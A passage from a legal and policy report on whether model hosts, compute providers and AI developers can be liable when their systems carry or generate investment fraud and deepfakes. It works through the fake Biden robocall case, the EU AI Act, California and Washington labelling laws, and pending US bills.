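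A host that only stores a model sees its downloads but not users' prompts, though it can also learn from the model card and users' comments. It would learn more from a card that advertises "the chief executive's voice, good enough to fool his own staff" than from any number of downloads.

A host that runs the model could see much more. Models usually cannot process encrypted text, so the host's machines must hold each request in readable form, at least briefly. Whether an employee can read it later depends on the contract and the settings. Some hosts promise business customers that they will not keep prompts or answers, while others store them for a limited time to investigate abuse.

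A compute provider rents out machines and keeps them running. It knows who the customer is, how they pay, which chips they use and how much data moves in and out. It may look more closely at someone who wants thousands of scarce chips. But its contracts usually restrict it from inspecting customers' data, and customers can make inspection harder. They can use confidential computing, for example, in which the hardware keeps data encrypted in memory so that even the provider's engineers ordinarily cannot read it.

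### Applying the tests

The host can silence a customer by taking down a model, and the compute provider can do so by closing an account, but these powers are not selective enough to amount to ultimate authority over a statement. Meta can at least reject one advertisement and accept the next. To stop the guarantee, a compute provider would have to shut down the whole app, which also writes advertisements for florists.

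A host that runs a model has a little more influence over the words. It may compress the weights to run the model on fewer chips, which can make the answers less accurate, and it may choose default settings that the builder never changes. If the compressed model's answers contain invented returns more often than the original's, the host has contributed to the false guarantee. But Ruth, the accountant, was not the maker of the lithium company's report, even though she contributed far more to it by inventing the company's bank balance.

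The remark in *Janus* about merely hosting a document on a website applies even more clearly to stored weights because, unlike a prospectus, they contain nothing that an investor could read as a claim about the lithium company until someone prompts the model.

Neither company disseminates the guarantee in version B. The host sends the draft to the app, the app shows it to the promoter, and the promoter publishes it. Version C is harder because the lithium company's website and AI agent may both run on rented servers. The compute provider would then own the machine that sends the buyer the false answer about the debt. The provider would physically deliver the lie, but in the way that Justice Breyer's mailroom clerk delivers an envelope without knowing what is in it.

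The buyer's lawyer could try to give the provider that knowledge by sending it the filing that shows the $3 million debt and asking it to take the agent offline. If the provider ignored the letter, the buyer could argue that it was now knowingly spreading a false statement, but she would probably still lose. A stranger's letter about a customer's accounts does not show that the provider intended to deceive anyone, and Section 230 would probably protect the provider because the answer came from its customer's agent.

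Reliance is an even bigger obstacle here than it was in *Stoneridge*. The suppliers in that case had signed sham contracts, although investors never saw them. A compute provider's contract with the app builder is genuine, as are the price and the service, so there is no deception by the provider for the buyer to have relied on.

The SEC and the FTC would also have a weak case without evidence that the host or the provider had some warning about this promoter, because rented computers have so many honest uses.

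### The fake Biden robocall

A case from the telephone network shows how an infrastructure company can be liable for its own statements. On 21 January 2024, two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary, thousands of voters received a recorded call in a voice that sounded like President Joe Biden's. The voice told them to "save your vote for the November election", implying that they could not vote in both elections.

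Steve Kramer, a political consultant, had written the script. He emailed it to an acquaintance, a street magician, at 8:57 on Saturday morning and had two versions of the recording by 10:13, according to the *Forfeiture Order* (2024) of the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates US phone companies. The magician made the recordings with software from Eleven Labs, an AI voice company, and Kramer's father paid him $150.

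Kramer hired Voice Broadcasting, a firm that sends recorded calls, and told it to spoof the caller ID, which means displaying a false number. The number belonged to Kathleen Sullivan, a former chair of the state's Democratic Party, who knew nothing about the calls and was leading an effort to get people to vote for Biden in the same primary. Voice Broadcasting made 9,581 calls using the equipment of an affiliated company, Life Corporation. Life sent several thousand of them through Lingo Telecom, the carrier that put them onto the public phone network.

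Lingo did more than carry the calls. US carriers must attach a digital signature to calls that they originate over the internet, telling other carriers how far to trust the caller ID. The signature has three levels:

- **A:** the carrier knows its customer and has verified that the customer may use the number.
- **B:** the carrier knows its customer but has not verified the number.
- **C:** the carrier has no relationship with whoever started the call.

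Lingo gave the calls an A rating. According to the FCC's *Notice of Apparent Liability for Forfeiture* (2024), it based the rating on a one-page form from 2021, on which Life had ticked a box certifying that it would identify its customers and that they were entitled to use their numbers. Lingo had taken no steps to check that anyone was entitled to use Sullivan's number. The FCC thought the false rating had made other carriers less likely to block the calls or flag them as suspicious.

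### Who paid, and for what

| | Part in the calls | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Eleven Labs | Its software cloned the voice | Not a target of either FCC penalty or of the voters' lawsuit |
| Steve Kramer | Wrote the script, chose the false number and ordered the calls | $6 million FCC fine for spoofing; $22,500 in damages to three voters; acquitted of state crimes |
| Voice Broadcasting and Life | Made the calls | Settled the voters' lawsuit by agreeing to new checks, with no payment in the published terms |
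| Lingo | Put calls on the phone network and vouched for the number | $1 million civil penalty to settle the FCC's case over its ratings; settled the voters' lawsuit on confidential terms |

The FCC had proposed a $2 million penalty for Lingo, or $1,000 for each of 2,000 calls it had verified. That August, the FCC's *Order* (2024) approved a settlement that halved the penalty. Lingo admitted the facts about how it had rated the calls, but not that it had broken the rule. According to the settlement, Lingo had also relied on earlier research into Life and on Life's 16-year record as a customer. Lingo told the court in the voters' case that it was a victim of the scheme, not a participant, according to Law360's *League of Women Voters of New Hampshire et al v. Kramer*.

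The FCC fined Kramer for displaying a false number with intent to defraud and cause harm, and noted that this violation does not depend on what the caller says. It penalized Lingo, the carrier, for vouching for that number. Neither penalty was for lying to voters about the election. If Kramer had displayed his own number and Lingo had verified it, Lingo could have delivered the same recording without breaking the rule. Inside Global Tech (2024) noted that the FCC did not accuse either of them of violating the Telephone Consumer Protection Act, the main federal robocall law.

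The voters and the League of Women Voters sued under that law, as well as the Voting Rights Act and two New Hampshire election statutes. All three voters had recognised that the call was fake and voted anyway. They could still win, because these laws did not require them to have believed the message. By contrast, an investor who saw through a false advertisement would have no claim under Rule 10b-5.

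Kramer never responded to the lawsuit, so the court entered a default judgment against him in November 2025. Insurance Journal (2025) reports that he refuses to pay the voters or the FCC. At his criminal trial, he told the jury that he wanted to warn people about AI. He also argued that the state's voter suppression law did not apply because the primary was a meaningless straw poll.

Voice Broadcasting and Life argued that Kramer alone was responsible for the message, but Judge Steven McAuliffe refused to dismiss the case in the U.S. District Court for the District of New Hampshire's *Order* (2025). The plaintiffs alleged that Voice Broadcasting had suggested adding a sentence telling people to phone Sullivan's number if they wanted no more calls. The judge inferred that the firm knew what was in the recording because it had noticed something missing. A compute provider rarely has this kind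 of evidence about a particular message.

The robocall law also covers companies further down the chain than *Janus* does. It applies to anyone who "initiates" a call, which the FCC has interpreted to include companies so involved in placing the call that they should count as initiating it. One factor is whether a calling platform knowingly let its clients use it for unlawful purposes. McAuliffe cited a Florida case in which a carrier had allegedly received about 250 warnings about fraudulent calls and kept connecting them. Under Rule 10b-5, such warnings would help prove scienter, but they would not make the carrier the maker of the callers' statements.

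### When a host or provider could be a primary violator

A model host could make the same mistake as Lingo. Suppose a fraudster uploads a chatbot and describes it as the lithium company's official assistant for investors. The host gives it a badge reading "official, identity verified", although the fraudster only ticked a box. The buyer sees the badge, asks the chatbot about debt, trusts the answer and buys shares.

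The host is the maker of the badge, and Section 230 would not normally protect its own words. The buyer also saw the badge and relied on it, whereas Lingo's rating was mainly a signal to other carriers. Scienter would be the main dispute. If the host's managers knew that nobody checked identities, they were knowingly telling the public something false, and the buyer would have a plausible claim. If an employee did check and was fooled by a forged document, the host was careless at most. A court might also ask whether a badge about identity was important enough to the buyer's decision, but investors would probably care whether an answer about a company's debt came from the company.

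Promoting a harmful model is different from vouching for it. Say someone has trained a model to imitate the lithium company's chief executive, and the host puts it on its front page under the heading "fool anyone". The host has told its users the truth about the model, and an investor who later hears the fake executive on the phone has never seen that page. She would therefore struggle to show that the host deceived her, even if it plainly wanted people to use the model for fraud. The FTC would have a better case, because the host promoted a product for impersonation and had every reason to know how customers would use it. The SEC could bring an aiding-and-abetting claim if someone used the model in a securities fraud.

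A compute provider could also become involved by designing a system for a customer it knows is a fraudster, much as the plaintiffs accused Cisco of doing for Chinese officials. If its engineers only set up fast, reliable servers for a fake investment site, the provider is a helper. But if they write the program that generates fake account balances, and the provider runs the site, the provider is knowingly showing investors false figures. That is much closer to Francis Lorenzo's emails, provided the site deals in securities and the engineers' knowledge counts as the provider's.

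How a provider is paid does not by itself decide whether it is liable. A 5 percent share of everything the site collects would be evidence of what the provider knew, as Waltham's 50 cents a clock was, and would give the SEC larger profits to recover. But such a share does not turn a helper into a maker, and a provider that charges its normal hourly rate can still be liable if it knowingly sends investors false figures.

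Some technology companies rent out computers, train models and sell apps. Suppose the advertising app's autopilot posts the guarantee, and the same company's cloud division has already linked the promoter to three earlier frauds. Investors' best argument that the company disseminated the guarantee is that it built the app. The cloud division's records could help show that the company was reckless, though a court that followed the Exxon jury instruction would require proof that a single official knew both about the promoter and about what the autopilot was doing.

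The result may also depend on the group's corporate structure. If the cloud business and the app business are separate subsidiaries, a court that follows *Janus* will probably treat them as separate companies, even if they share branding and offices. The cloud subsidiary would then be a helper whose files contain useful evidence. The parent might still be liable as a control person.

### Whether to put duties this far upstream

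The best argument for giving these companies duties is that a fraudster can change his name and his app in an afternoon, but he still needs a computer to run the model on, and relatively few companies rent out large numbers of advanced chips. Regulators of phone calls have similarly turned to the companies that carry the calls. In 2025 a task force of state attorneys general warned 50 wholesale carriers about illegal robocalls, according to *2025 State AG Robocall Enforcement Trends*, an article from Wiley, a law firm that represented Lingo before the FCC.

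The robocall settlements give examples of such duties. The law firm Mintz (2024) explains that Lingo must confirm each customer's identity and line of business from independent records, and may give an A rating only when it supplied the phone number itself. The *Consent Judgment* (2025) of the U.S. District Court for the District of New Hampshire requires Voice Broadcasting and Life to obtain a signed statement for every caller ID and to have an employee listen to each recorded message before the calls go out.

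But checking customers' identities would not have stopped Kramer. Lingo's customer was Life, a real company it had dealt with for 16 years, and Kramer was a real consultant who hired Voice Broadcasting in his own name. The FCC wrote that Lingo "would have likely discovered the hoax" if it had known its customers properly. That is true only if knowing a customer includes checking the phone number, which would have taken one call to Sullivan.

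Reviewing content is also much easier for a calling firm than for a model host. Voice Broadcasting could have reviewed all 9,581 calls by listening to one recording that lasts under a minute. A model host may produce millions of different answers a day, so it would have to use software to review them. Suppose 100 out of ten million requests are for fraudulent advertisements. A filter that catches 90 of these and wrongly flags one honest request in a thousand would flag about 10,000 honest ones. Neither the filter nor an employee could tell from the text whether the lithium company has a contract with a carmaker.

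Lawful users would bear much of the burden. A hospital or a law firm may rent computers because the provider promises not to look at its data, a promise the provider could not keep if it had to screen prompts. Identity checks would burden users less, but they can exclude students, people without the right documents, and researchers who have good reason to stay anonymous. A fraudster could still download a voice-cloning model and run it on his own computer, where neither the model host nor the compute provider would see what he did with it.

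Penalties can also harm a company's other customers. Two weeks after the robocall, the FCC told all US-based voice providers that they could block all of Lingo's calls if Lingo did not control illegal traffic within 48 hours. Such a block would have cut off businesses with no connection to Kramer. A compute provider facing a similar threat would probably close any account that drew a complaint, including some held by honest companies whose competitors had reported them.

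A duty to act on specific and credible warnings is easier to justify than a duty to screen everything, because it does not require a company to read its other customers' data. Requiring companies to check what they vouch for would burden them even less. Lingo knew its customer but had not verified the number, so it could truthfully have given the calls a B rating. The next carrier would then have known that nobody had checked whether the caller had a right to use Sullivan's number.

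## 2024 to 2026: statutes that assign the duty to a named company

Lingo paid $1 million because FCC rules require phone carriers to rate calls accurately, so nobody had to decide whether Lingo made Steve Kramer's statements or joined his scheme. Legislatures have begun to write similar duties for AI companies. A company that breaks one is primarily liable for the breach, even if someone else published the AI output.

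However, most of these duties only require companies to label AI output or pay for physical harm, and few would help the lithium buyer recover her $8,000.

### The European Union's labelling rules

The EU's 2024 AI Act assigns most of its duties to providers and deployers. A provider develops an AI system, or has someone else develop it, and puts it on the market or into use under its own name. A deployer uses the system in its work. The builder of the advertising app is a provider even though another company trained the model, and the promoter is a deployer.

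Article 50 gives them different duties:

- If a system talks to people, its provider must make sure they know it is an AI, unless that is obvious.
- If a system generates audio, images, video or text, its provider must mark the output in a form that other software can detect. Tools that only do standard editing are exempt.
- A deployer who uses AI to make a deepfake must disclose that it is artificial.
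- A deployer who publishes AI-written text to inform the public about a matter of public interest must disclose that too, unless a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility.

The EU amended the act through the Digital Omnibus on AI, a regulation that entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. It postponed the rules for high-risk systems, but COBALT's *Digital Omnibus on AI* notes that Article 50 still applied from 2 August. Lewis Silkin's *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026) describes the one exception, which gave systems already on the market before that date until 2 December to start marking their output. Breaking Article 50 can cost a company up to €15 million or 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

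If the promoter advertised his shares in France, the app's builder would have to mark the picture of the car in version A and the invented guarantee in version B. In version C, the agent's provider would have to make sure the buyer knew she was talking to software.

But Article 50 does not require any of this output to be true. An agent can say it is an AI, falsely deny a $3 million debt, and still comply. The builder of an app that writes honest advertisements for florists violates the article if it leaves out the mark. The act also gives the buyer no right to damages. The European Commission proposed a separate directive in 2022 to help people harmed by AI sue, but withdrew it in 2025.

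A mark could still help show that software produced the picture. The buyer kept only a screenshot, which normally lacks the original file's metadata, but a watermark in the pixels might survive.

### When a customer becomes the provider

Article 25 of the AI Act deals with companies that change a product as it moves down the supply chain. It covers high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants or decide who gets credit. A company takes over the provider's duties if it:

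1. puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system that is already on the market;
2. substantially modifies a high-risk system; or
3. changes the purpose of another system so that it becomes high-risk.

For example, a bank that uses a general chatbot to decide who gets a loan becomes the provider of a high-risk system. The chatbot's original provider must normally give the bank the information it needs to comply, unless the original provider had clearly ruled out high-risk uses.

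Liability under *Janus* depends on who had the final say over a statement, whereas the duty under Article 25 depends on what a company did to a product. What a company did is easier to establish from outside, because a trademark is public and a modification leaves records. But writing advertisements is not a high-risk use under the act, so Article 25 would not apply to the penny-stock promotion.

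### Compensation for injuries but not for lost savings

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive lets victims claim compensation for damage caused by defective products placed on the market from 9 December 2026, and it treats software, including AI, as a product. A victim must prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that anyone was careless. The maker of a defective component can be liable along with the manufacturer, so a victim could sue both an app builder and the developer of the model inside the app. If a company refuses a court order to disclose evidence, the court presumes that the product was defective, which would help a victim who has never seen the system prompt.

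The directive covers death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property, and the loss or corruption of data. If a faulty agent erased the lithium buyer's family photographs, she could claim the cost of recovering them, but not the money she lost on her shares, because the directive excludes purely financial loss. It would also exclude Joshua Bouck's losses in the China Liberal scheme. A European victim in his position who became ill after losing his savings might claim for the illness but not for the savings, though the company would dispute that its software caused the illness.

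Companies could also argue that a false sentence is not a product, because the directive's preamble excludes information such as the content of an e-book. Victims could answer that the defective product is the software that generated the sentence. Neither argument changes the rule on financial loss, so investors would have to rely on national fraud and negligence laws, which the directive leaves in place.

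### California's separate duties

California's approach is closer to the supply chain described at the start of this report, because it gives developers, platforms and model hosts different duties. The California Legislature's *California AI Transparency Act* (2025) amended an act from the year before and set these thresholds and dates:

| | Which companies | Duty | Starts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Its system is publicly accessible in California and has over 1 million monthly visitors or users | Offer a free tool for detecting its own output; put a hidden disclosure in images, video and audio, and let users add a visible one | 2 August 2026 |
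| Large platform | Social networks, file-sharing services, mass messaging services and search engines with over 2 million unique monthly users | Detect standard data about a file's origin and show it to users; not knowingly remove it | 1 January 2027 |
| Model host | Any site where Californians can download a generative system's code or weights | Not knowingly offer a system that fails to add the disclosures | 1 January 2027 |

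A developer that licenses its system must also require the licensee to keep the disclosures working. If the developer learns that the licensee has disabled them, it must revoke the licence within 96 hours.

The penalty is $5,000 per violation, and only the state's attorney general, a city attorney or a county counsel can sue for it. Each day counts as a separate violation for developers and platforms, so a developer that leaves out the hidden disclosure for 30 days could owe at least $150,000. The provision on daily violations does not mention model hosts, so they may owe much less.

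The act covers a host whether or not it charges for downloads (Mayer Brown, 2025). But the duty does not extend to hosts that only run models for customers, or to compute providers. It is unclear whether a host may offer a model from a developer with only 10,000 users, since a developer that small has no duty to add disclosures. If hosts may offer such models, the act does not cover a little-known voice-cloning tool.

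Morgan Lewis' *New California AI Disclosure Rules Become Operative* (2026) notes that the act does not apply to AI-written text, so the guarantee in version B would not need a hidden disclosure. The car in version A would need one if the app were popular enough. The EU would require a mark on both. The two sets of rules are otherwise similar. One reason, according to the California State Senate's *California's Landmark AI Transparency Law Took Effect August 1* (2026), is that the chairs of a European working group drew on California's act when they wrote a voluntary code on marking.

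### Washington's narrower law

Washington's H.B. 1170 takes effect on 1 February 2027. It requires a developer with over a million monthly users to include data about origin in the images, audio and video that its system creates or materially alters, but only as far as is "commercially and technically reasonable" (Washington State Legislature, *Engrossed Second Substitute House Bill 1170*, 2026). Changes such as cropping or adjusting brightness do not count as material alterations. An earlier version would have required a public detection tool, but a committee removed that duty, according to the *Senate Bill Report*.

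In *New State AI Laws Create Dual Misrepresentation Risk* (2026), Pao, Brien and Quinn, partners at the law firm Cooley, read the threshold as a million users in Washington. The committee had proposed that threshold, but the final wording seems to count users anywhere, as long as people in Washington can use the system. The difference is large because the state has only about eight million people.

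The law treats a violation as an unfair or deceptive act, without requiring proof that anyone was deceived. Only the attorney general can enforce it, under the state's Consumer Protection Act, which sets the penalties. The law also exempts business-to-business uses and sales. The lithium promoter's app would be exempt, however many customers it had, because its builder sells it to small businesses.

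### No blaming the software in California

Another California law, Assembly Bill 316, is more useful to people who have lost money. Since 1 January 2026, it has barred defendants that developed, modified or used an AI from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. This rules out the defence that the tribunal thought Air Canada was making about its chatbot.

The law does not create a new right to sue, and defendants can still dispute causation, foreseeability and other people's share of the blame. If, in version C, the lithium buyer sued in California for negligent misrepresentation, the company could not argue that the agent had acted alone, but it could still argue that it had tested the agent carefully. She would still have to prove scienter in a Rule 10b-5 claim, because a state cannot remove an element of a federal claim.

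### Compliance reports as evidence

Pao and colleagues suggest that disclosure laws could help investors indirectly. From 1 January 2027, for instance, New York will require developers of the most advanced models to report serious safety incidents within 72 hours. Investors' lawyers can then check whether a developer told investors something different from what it told the regulator.

In October 2023, a car operated by Cruise, General Motors' self-driving subsidiary, hit a pedestrian and dragged her about 20 feet. Cruise publicly suggested that the car had stopped on impact, and the full account came out only after California suspended the company's permit. Investors sued, and in March 2025 a federal judge in Michigan used the regulatory record to find that they had adequately alleged both falsity and scienter.

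This evidence is most useful to a company's shareholders, and the lithium buyer does not own shares in the app's builder. The new reports are also mainly about catastrophic risks, so a developer is unlikely to report that its model invents investment returns.

### Proposals in Congress

In early December 2026, Congress was discussing three bills on the most advanced AI models. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that all three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, without overriding stronger state laws. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before release. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards.

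Of these measures, the SAFE AI Act matters most for liability. It is a discussion draft from Democrats Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs and Republican Celeste Maloy. According to Hashim and colleagues, it would hold developers liable for "unintended actions their models take against third-parties". *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) mentions civil penalties but not compensation. Beyer said the sponsors were still seeking comments on the text.

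A lack of intent to deceive protects a company under Rule 10b-5, but under this proposal it would be part of the case against the developer. What the draft covers depends on whose intent counts. If the developer's intent counts, the draft could cover even a lie that a scammer asked for. If the user's intent counts, it might cover version B, where the promoter did not ask for a guaranteed return, but not version A.

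The word "against" is another problem for investors. A model that breaks into another company's computers has clearly acted against that company, and Jacobs cited that kind of incident as a reason for the bill. A wrong answer about a company's debt is less clearly an action against the person who asked. The Supreme Court read "subjects" narrowly in *Cisco*, so sponsors who want to cover false statements should mention false statements explicitly.

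Other proposals would also give developers duties or make them easier to sue:

- **The CLAIM Act.** Wu (2026), in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, reports that Trahan's draft would make it easier for third parties to sue developers over harm that their AI agents cause.
- **The AI LEAD Act.** This 2025 Senate bill would treat an AI system as a product and let victims sue its developer. The text from the Senate Judiciary Committee allows class actions, and Leake & Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers* notes that victims would have four years to sue after they discovered, or should have discovered, the harm and its cause.
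- **A duty of care.** In September 2026, senators discussed letting the commerce secretary ask developers for proof that they take reasonable steps to prevent harm, according to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026). The developers would answer to the government rather than to victims.

The AI LEAD Act is the most promising of these for investors because its definition of harm includes financial injury. It would also avoid two of the obstacles in *Bouck*. *Central Bank* would not bar the claim, because Congress would have created it and named the defendant, and SLUSA would not apply, because the claim would be federal. Investors would still have to show that a defect in the software caused their losses, and Section 230 could still protect a developer whose tool only repeated a scammer's words.

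Two other bills would do little for investors. Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2026) describes the Artificial Intelligence Scam Prevention Act, which would ban using AI to impersonate someone with intent to defraud. That duty falls on the impersonator, whom investors can usually already sue if they can find him. The RISE Act would protect developers from some lawsuits if they published information about their training data and testing, according to VentureBeat's *Senator's RISE Act would require AI developers to list training data*.

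None of these proposals would reverse *Central Bank*. Senator Arlen Specter tried to do so in 2009 with a bill that would have let investors sue anyone who knowingly or recklessly gave substantial assistance to a securities fraud. Congress did not pass it and instead ordered a study of the question in the Dodd-Frank Act. Congress could still make the change by adding a few words to section 20(e), which already lets the SEC sue those who give such assistance.

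Any bill that Congress has not passed by 3 January 2027, when its current term ends, will have to start again. Quick passage looks unlikely. In September, Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills, according to *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

### Comparing the designs

| | Whose duty | Fault required | Remedy | Is a defrauded investor paid? |
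|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 50 | Providers and deployers | No intent to deceive | Fines | No |
| EU Product Liability Directive | Manufacturers, including makers of software and components | None, but the product must be defective | Compensation for injury, property and data | No |
| California AI Transparency Act | Large developers, large platforms and model hosts | None for developers; knowledge for hosts | $5,000 per violation | No |
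| Washington H.B. 1170 | Large developers of consumer tools | Failure to do what is reasonable | Action by the attorney general | Not through a suit of her own |
| California A.B. 316 | Anyone who developed, modified or used the AI | Whatever the underlying claim requires | None of its own | Only if another law gives her a claim |
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Developers of the most advanced models | Unsettled | Civil penalties; liability to third parties | Perhaps, if false statements count as "actions" |
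| AI LEAD Act (bill) | Developers and some deployers | Depends on the claim; often a lack of reasonable care | Damages, penalties and court orders | Possibly |

The laws already in force rarely require proof of intent, but they do not compensate investors for their losses. Governments may find it easier to agree on labeling rules than on who should bear a large financial loss.

### Cost, speech and open models

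Companies complain about the cost of complying with many different rules. Pao and colleagues point out that California allows 15 days to report a serious safety incident, while New York allows three. User thresholds spare small companies most of this work, but they also exempt a 400-customer app designed to pump up penny stocks.

Liability could cost far more than labelling. If one invented guarantee misled 500 investors who each lost $8,000, the app's builder could owe $4 million, or about 138,000 monthly subscriptions at the $29 Rytr charged. A defence for builders that took reasonable care would answer much of this objection and give them a reason to test for invented returns, but it would leave some victims without compensation.

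The speech objection has had mixed success in court. The AI company xAI challenged a different California law, which requires developers to publish information about their training data. In March 2026 a federal judge refused to block the law while the case continued, reasoning that consumers could use the information to judge a model's quality. Pao and colleagues note that the ruling did not decide the merits and that xAI appealed.

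A duty to publish facts about one's own product is easier to defend than a duty to police what other people say. In August 2025 another federal judge ruled that Section 230 overrode a California law requiring large platforms to remove or label deceptive election deepfakes. The Transparency Act requires less of platforms, which only have to pass on information already in the file, but they could still argue that Section 230 protects them from that duty.

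Open models are the hardest problem for labelling laws because a fraudster who runs one himself can delete the code that adds the disclosure. California's duty on model hosts may make models without disclosures harder to find, but it applies only if the host knows that a model lacks them, and a site in another country may ignore the law. Careful labelling elsewhere could also help the fraudster if people come to assume that an unlabelled picture is real.

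The *Strict Liability Model Bill One Pager* (2026), from the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risks, proposes making developers liable for what others do with their published weights, including modified versions, for five years after release. This liability would cover only reasonably foreseeable catastrophic harm, so it would not help someone who lost $8,000 on a penny stock. The institute's *Product Liability Model Bill One Pager* (2026) would treat the developer as the manufacturer unless someone else had altered the model substantially and unforeseeably. A developer could easily foresee someone deleting the code that adds a label, so it might remain liable after a fraudster did this.

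Still, many fraudsters will not bother with open models. The China Liberal scammers allegedly used the tools that came with their Meta advertising accounts, which already gave them a way to reach the people they were targeting.
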